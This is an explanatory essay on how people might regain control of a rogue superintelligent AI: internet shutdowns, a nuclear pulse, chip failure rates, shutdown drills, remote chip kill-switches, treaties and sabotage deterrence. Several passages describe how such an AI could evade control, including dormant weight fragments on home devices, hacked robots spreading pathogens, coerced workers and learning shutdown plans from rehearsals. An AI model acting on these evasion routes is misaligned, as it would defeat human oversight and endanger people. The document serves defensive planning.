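Whether an internet shutdown would work depends on how fast the AI could still copy itself and how fast people could still remove the copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying is twice as fast as removal. A shutdown that slowed copying by 90% and removal by 50% would leave copying at 40% of the speed of removal, so the copies would eventually die out. But if it slowed removal by 95%, copying would be four times as fast as removal, which is worse than before the shutdown. Emergency radios and printed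 instructions are therefore important, because they could help people keep removing copies while the internet is down.

A nuclear pulse is more of a gamble, because nobody can undo it. Suppose that officials think they have a 20% chance of regaining control without one. They estimate a 30% chance that the pulse would cripple the AI, which would raise their chance of regaining control to 90%. If it failed, their chance would fall to 5%, because they would have crippled themselves instead. Their overall chance with the pulse would be:

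0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 30.5%

That is better than 20%, so the pulse looks worthwhile if retaliation is ignored. If nuclear war would mean certain failure, a risk of war above about 34% would make the pulse the worse choice. Even with no risk of war, it would be the worse choice if the officials had started with a 40% chance of regaining control by other means.

The comparison also depends on what the AI needs. If it still relied on people to run power stations and make repairs, a long blackout would hurt both sides, but people can survive for a while without electricity. If it had shielded servers with their own power and robots to maintain them, the same blackout might leave only the AI able to act. Vermeer assumed an AI close to the second kind, which helps explain his bleak conclusions.

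Vermeer told Vox that against a malevolent AI spread around the world, "we have only bad options left to us", although he thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 436*, took the paper to mean that humanity could currently expect to lose such a fight. That is a fair reading of the extreme case, but Vermeer didn't examine a coordinated international response, or a rogue AI caught while it was still in a few data centres.

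Officials would be most willing to try something this destructive once everything else had failed, but by then the AI would probably have had more time to shield its servers and find its own power sources.

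## What the system would still need, and what could be prepared in advance

An AI with shielded servers and its own power supply would still need somebody to refuel the generators, clear blocked cooling pipes and replace broken parts. People do all of that now. This is the best reason to think people could stop a superintelligence, because they might not have to find every copy. They could cut off its supplies and wait for the machines to fail.

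Gruetzemacher lists five things that an advanced AI would depend on to survive: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. He thinks it would need all five to operate on a global scale, though it might survive in one area with fewer.

How hard it would be to supply the electricity depends on the scale. A server with eight GPUs draws roughly 10 kilowatts. Solar panels in a sunny place produce about a fifth of their rated output on average, so the server would need about 50 kilowatts of panels, or some 250 square metres, plus batteries for the night with about the capacity of two electric car batteries. A large barn could hold all this. A 100-megawatt data centre would need 10,000 times as much, including 2.5 square kilometres of panels, which would be hard to hide and would take many workers to build.

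Replacement chips are harder to obtain than power. Barnett and colleagues describe chip production as costly and fragile, with only a few dozen highly advanced factories. Those factories need machines and chemicals from specialised suppliers in several countries. An AI that lost people's cooperation would probably have to rely on the chips that already existed.

### How long the chips would last

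Meta's records from training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs give a rough idea of how fast chips fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' fast memory.

Meta's published share for faulty GPUs is 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The mistake is almost certainly in the percentage, because the counts for all the causes add up to 419, while the percentages add up to only about 95%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, repeats the 30.1%.

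Using the counts, the yearly rate of chip and memory faults is:

148 + 72 = 220 faults in 54 days

220 × 365 / 54 ≈ 1,490 faults a year

1,490 / 16,384 ≈ 9% of the chips

If faults continued at the same rate and each permanently disabled a different chip, about 40% of the chips would still work after ten years without repairs.

But these faults were interruptions, which don't always mean a dead chip. Some GPUs work again after a restart, and one bad GPU can interrupt a job several times. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, detected 38,236 obvious failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. That is about four per GPU, yet the system spent 97% of its time on useful training.

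A newer training run had fewer faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a run on about 32,000 GPUs, and attributes just over 30% of them to faulty GPU computation or memory. With eight GPUs in each server, those faults amount to about 3% of the chips a year. Part of the improvement came from quickly taking faulty GPUs out of service, so an abandoned data centre might have more faults. Its chips would also get older and dustier, and neither training run lasted long enough to measure the effect.

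How soon these faults would stop an AI depends on how many chips have to work at once. At the 9% rate, a training run that needs all 16,384 would have a chip or memory fault every six hours. At the same rate, a copy of the AI that needs all eight GPUs in its server would have about a 48% chance of running for a year without one, compared with about 78% at the 3% rate. If the copy could run on any four of the eight, it would have enough working GPUs for nearly ten years on average, even at the 9% rate, though other parts of the server might fail sooner.

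Meta's engineers needed to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, because software handled the other interruptions. Software can restart a job and avoid a broken machine, but it can't fit a new chip or deliver diesel. Without people, a large data centre would probably stop within days or weeks for lack of fuel or cooling, whereas its chips could take years to fail.

### The case that intelligence is not enough

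Vermeer was pessimistic about stopping an AI that had spread around the world, but he is sceptical that an AI could kill everyone. He studied the question for RAND in 2025 with his colleagues Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he named four things an AI would need to do: aim at extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, get help from people while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without people. It would need to keep going because some people would survive the first disaster. For example, a disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive.

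This argues strongly against easy extinction, but less strongly against loss of control. An AI could escape its operators' control while everyone was still alive and keeping its servers running. It might also cause extinction without aiming to, if it was indifferent to people and pursued some other goal in a way that made the planet uninhabitable. The last of Vermeer's conditions is the most reassuring, because an AI that needs people has a reason to keep enough of them alive and working.

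In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world, and argue that policy should concentrate on keeping AI systems from gaining power. They also expect that a system will have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. That would catch an unreliable system, but a system preparing a treacherous turn would do the minor tasks well and be trusted with the important ones.

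Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that intelligence alone isn't dangerous. They say a system's influence depends on how independently it can act, what resources it has, which decisions people let it make, and how it works with other systems and organisations. A brilliant model that only writes text may do less harm than a mediocre one that controls a power grid. But they are less reassuring, pointing out that a system may have more technical access than its operators intended, or may influence someone who has the authority it lacks.

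An AI's actions could keep causing harm after it was switched off, for example if it had already released a pathogen or started a chain of failures in the power grid. Cutting off its supplies would work best against an AI whose plans required it to keep running for a long time.

### How a dependent system could respond

The easiest way for an AI to keep its supplies is to stay useful. Most of the workers it relied on would be doing their usual jobs. A technician who replaces a faulty GPU, for example, is usually following a work order and doesn't need to know what the chip was calculating. A system with money could pay an ordinary contractor for repairs. Some people might also help it knowingly, because it had persuaded or threatened them.

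Even if people cut off its supplies, the system could leave dormant copies behind. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among many home devices and leaves a small program running to monitor the news. When the program detects that people are reconnecting the networks, it reassembles the weights and restarts the AI. The AI would run slowly, as any large model would on a botnet. But a copy that stays off most of the time uses little power and wears out few chips, so waiting would do little to get rid of it.

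A third possibility is that the AI replaces human workers with robots. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an AI that hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread biological weapons, and then slowly rebuilds the infrastructure it needs. The paper calls this scenario simplified, and it leaves out much of the difficulty. The robots would have to keep power stations running straight away, and eventually mine materials and make chips. They could give the AI more time by taking working chips from broken servers. At the 9% failure rate, 16,384 chips would still leave about 6,600 working after ten years, enough for more than 800 servers with eight GPUs each.

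Building all this in secret would be risky. If people had, to invent a number, a 20% chance each year of discovering what the AI was doing, it would have a 64% chance of staying hidden for two years, but only about an 11% chance over ten.

The AI might not have to build the robots secretly, though. Hendrycks and colleagues note that several big technology companies are already developing humanoid robots for warehouses, factories and homes. If those robots became good enough to maintain data centres and power stations, companies would install them to save money. The AI would then depend less on people without having done anything suspicious.

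Both sides make assumptions about timing. Sceptics assume that an AI would become visibly dangerous while it still needed people, who would then stop helping it. Their opponents assume that it could wait or hide until it no longer needed people. The sceptics are probably right about an AI that appears suddenly in today's economy, because robots can't yet do the work it would need. Their argument would be much weaker if robots already did most maintenance.

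### Preparing to cut off the supplies

People could prepare to use an AI's physical dependence against it. The kill-switch bills concern whether a company can stop its own model and who may order the company to do so. The preparations below would also help if the company had lost control, or if nobody knew exactly which machines the AI was using.

#### Registering and concentrating chips

If AI chips were registered and gathered into a limited number of inspected data centres, officials would have a list of places to shut down in an emergency. Barnett and colleagues think bringing the chips together would take significant work.

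A register doesn't have to include every old chip to be useful. According to a 2025 forecast, AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, chips made after the register opened would provide 90% of the world's AI computing power two years later. But every year of delay would add many unregistered chips.

Concentrating computing power would be expensive for organisations that now keep their own servers, such as universities and hospitals. They would have to rent computing power elsewhere and send sensitive data to other people's buildings. Concentration would also make accidents and attacks more disruptive, as the strikes on Amazon's data centres showed. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would give governments much more authority over AI development.

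The register's coverage would depend largely on the smallest set of chips that owners had to declare. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested a limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Even then, a server able to run Mistral Large 4 might fall just below the limit. A higher limit would be easier to enforce but would miss more single servers. Developers might reduce this problem by making models that run only on approved hardware, but Barnett and colleagues rate that technology as far from ready.

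#### Rehearsed shutdowns

A data centre could practise shutting everything down, including its backup generators, as schools practise evacuating. Staff would find out whether the breakers worked, who had the keys and which customers had no alternative. Gruetzemacher adds that an automatic shutdown mechanism should disconnect the system if the mechanism itself is damaged, and that restarted machines should stay in a restricted mode until staff have checked them.

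Drills would disrupt training relatively little. Llama 3's training stopped 466 times in 54 days, including 47 planned stops, and still spent more than 90% of the time on useful work. If a site had 50,000 GPUs that rent for $3 an hour each, a four-hour drill would cost roughly $600,000 in lost rent, which is small compared with the billions such a site costs to build. Customers who rely on the models every minute could lose much more. The company running the site would also have to warn the grid operator, because Meta found that starting or stopping a large training job could change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts almost instantly.

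A shutdown rehearsal at one site would not deal with copies of the system at another. A capable system might also learn from the rehearsal how its operators plan to stop it, since the plans and messages would probably pass through computers it could read. Staff could keep some steps on paper and practise those while the system was off.

Governments could also prepare everyone else for a shutdown. Gruetzemacher suggests protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity, so that officials would be less afraid to act. Under his rule, officials should order a shutdown only once the danger from the AI is roughly as great as the damage the shutdown would do, so reducing that damage lets them act earlier. Stockpiles for a whole country would be expensive, but they would also help after a war or an ordinary disaster.

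#### Chips that stop without permission

Hall reports a suggestion from Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Every data-centre chip would need to receive a message from the authorities each minute, and would stop if the message didn't come. Officials could then switch off a chip without knowing where it was.

The authority would digitally sign each message with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature with the matching public key. Each message would also carry a new number, so that the chip could reject a recording of an old one. An AI could not forge permission if the mathematics was sound and the key stayed secret, but it could still try to steal the key or deceive the people who used it.

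The main drawback is the risk of accidental shutdowns. Even a service that works 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year, and chips that stopped after a minute without a message would stop all over the world during each outage. Letting them run for a day without a message would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but it would also give a dangerous system a day to respond, and copying Mistral Large 4 takes only 14 minutes on a fast connection.

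Someone would also have to hold the signing key. Neither China nor the United States is likely to buy chips that the other can switch off. The two governments could share control by requiring both of their signatures on every message. Either could then stop the chips by withholding its signature, which would help in an emergency but would also let either one shut down the other's economy in a dispute.

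The scheme would miss chips already sold, chips from countries that refused to join, and chips whose owners had disabled the check. At the failure rates above, between 63% and 85% of today's chips would still work in five years. Barnett and colleagues put hardware controls of this kind in their lowest category of readiness, meaning that no working prototypes exist. The scheme would also keep giving permission to a system that seemed to be behaving well.

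#### Manual controls for power and robots

Gruetzemacher also proposes that every large power plant and grid have a physical shutdown control that nobody can override through a computer. Restarting would require two authorised people to prove their identities in person. This would stop even the most skilled hacker from turning the power back on.

After an ordinary storm, though, those two people might have to travel to each site before homes got their power back. Staff would need training, and the controls would need guards because human saboteurs could use them too. The controls would also miss small private systems such as the solar panels on the barn. Governments could require the controls at large data centres as a condition of connecting to the grid. Ireland already sets conditions for new data centres, including that the owner provide generating capacity, so a shutdown rule would have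 to cover those generators too.

He makes a similar proposal for robots, which would need regular permission from computers under human control to keep working. This is the most direct way to stop an AI from replacing its human workforce with robots. But if the permission service failed, warehouses and hospital equipment could stop working too, and the rule wouldn't cover robots that the AI had designed and built itself.

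### Treaties and airstrikes

Force is much easier to use before a superintelligence exists. The project that might produce one needs thousands of chips in known buildings, there are no finished copies to hunt for, and nothing smarter than people is working to prevent its use. But governments would have to act against other people while the evidence of danger was still weak.

Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the big GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He later stressed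 that he meant action by states to enforce a treaty and opposed violence by individuals.

Yudkowsky's willingness to risk war follows from how bad he thinks the alternative is. Kraus (2025), in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recalls a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable". Much of the disagreement about his proposal is about how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone. Someone who thinks this is almost certain may accept a 10% risk of nuclear war to prevent it, while someone who puts the danger at 1% would find the same airstrike reckless.

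Chip factories might be a better target for a treaty than data centres. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide pause in making advanced AI chips, which rival countries could check fairly easily because the factories are large and few. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough. But at the failure rates above, half the existing chips would still work after 8 to 22 years. Training methods would also have to improve more slowly than they have, or developers could do more each year with the chips they already had.

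### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a treaty would hold without a threat behind it. They propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power knows that its rivals will sabotage any attempt to gain dominance through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads an AI project at Meta of the kind that rivals might want to sabotage.

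Their ladder of responses starts with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's weights or making GPUs fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling or power, then physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Covert sabotage could be hard to spot because large training runs fail so often. An extra GPU fault would hardly have surprised Meta's engineers in a run that had at least one every day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes 37 interruptions from numerical errors that engineers traced to seven machines, and some of those investigations took days. But a threat works only if the other side knows about it. A government that never learned its project had been sabotaged might try again.

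Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Spies or hackers could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction.

#### The objections about detection and escalation

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that such a standoff is stable only if countries can see one another's projects clearly and can reliably disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while leading models need many thousands of chips. But the computing power needed to train a given model may fall by a factor of three each year, the slow end of the estimates Barnett cites elsewhere. At that rate, a project that takes 16,384 chips today would need only about 600 in three years, and a rival could easily miss it.

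Barnett and Scher point out that the projects' security would also have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the weights, but poor enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. A company that improved its defences against thieves might make its rivals more nervous.

Even with good intelligence, attackers would often choose the wrong targets. Suppose that 20 of the world's 1,000 largest data centres housed a dangerous project. If spies identified 90% of those but also wrongly suspected 5% of the others, they would have 18 real targets and 49 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of the attacks would hit ordinary businesses.

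The other worry is that sabotage could escalate into war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage, and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate. These ratings are their own judgement, and they work at MIRI, which prefers an international agreement to halt AI development. The concern is still reasonable, because a government that loses a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars will be under pressure to retaliate and may not believe that the attack was aimed only at AI.

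An attack could also make the next project harder to find. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting far more effort into a secret weapons programme. An AI project's researchers and their methods would probably survive an attack on its data centre, and the researchers could start again with fewer chips at each site.

Hendrycks and colleagues partially answer these objections. They want governments to agree beforehand on what each step of the ladder means, to build large AI data centres far from cities, and to let rivals inspect them so that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers. Inspections would greatly reduce such mistakes, but rivals would also learn exactly where the important equipment was, and a government that expected an attack might refuse inspections.
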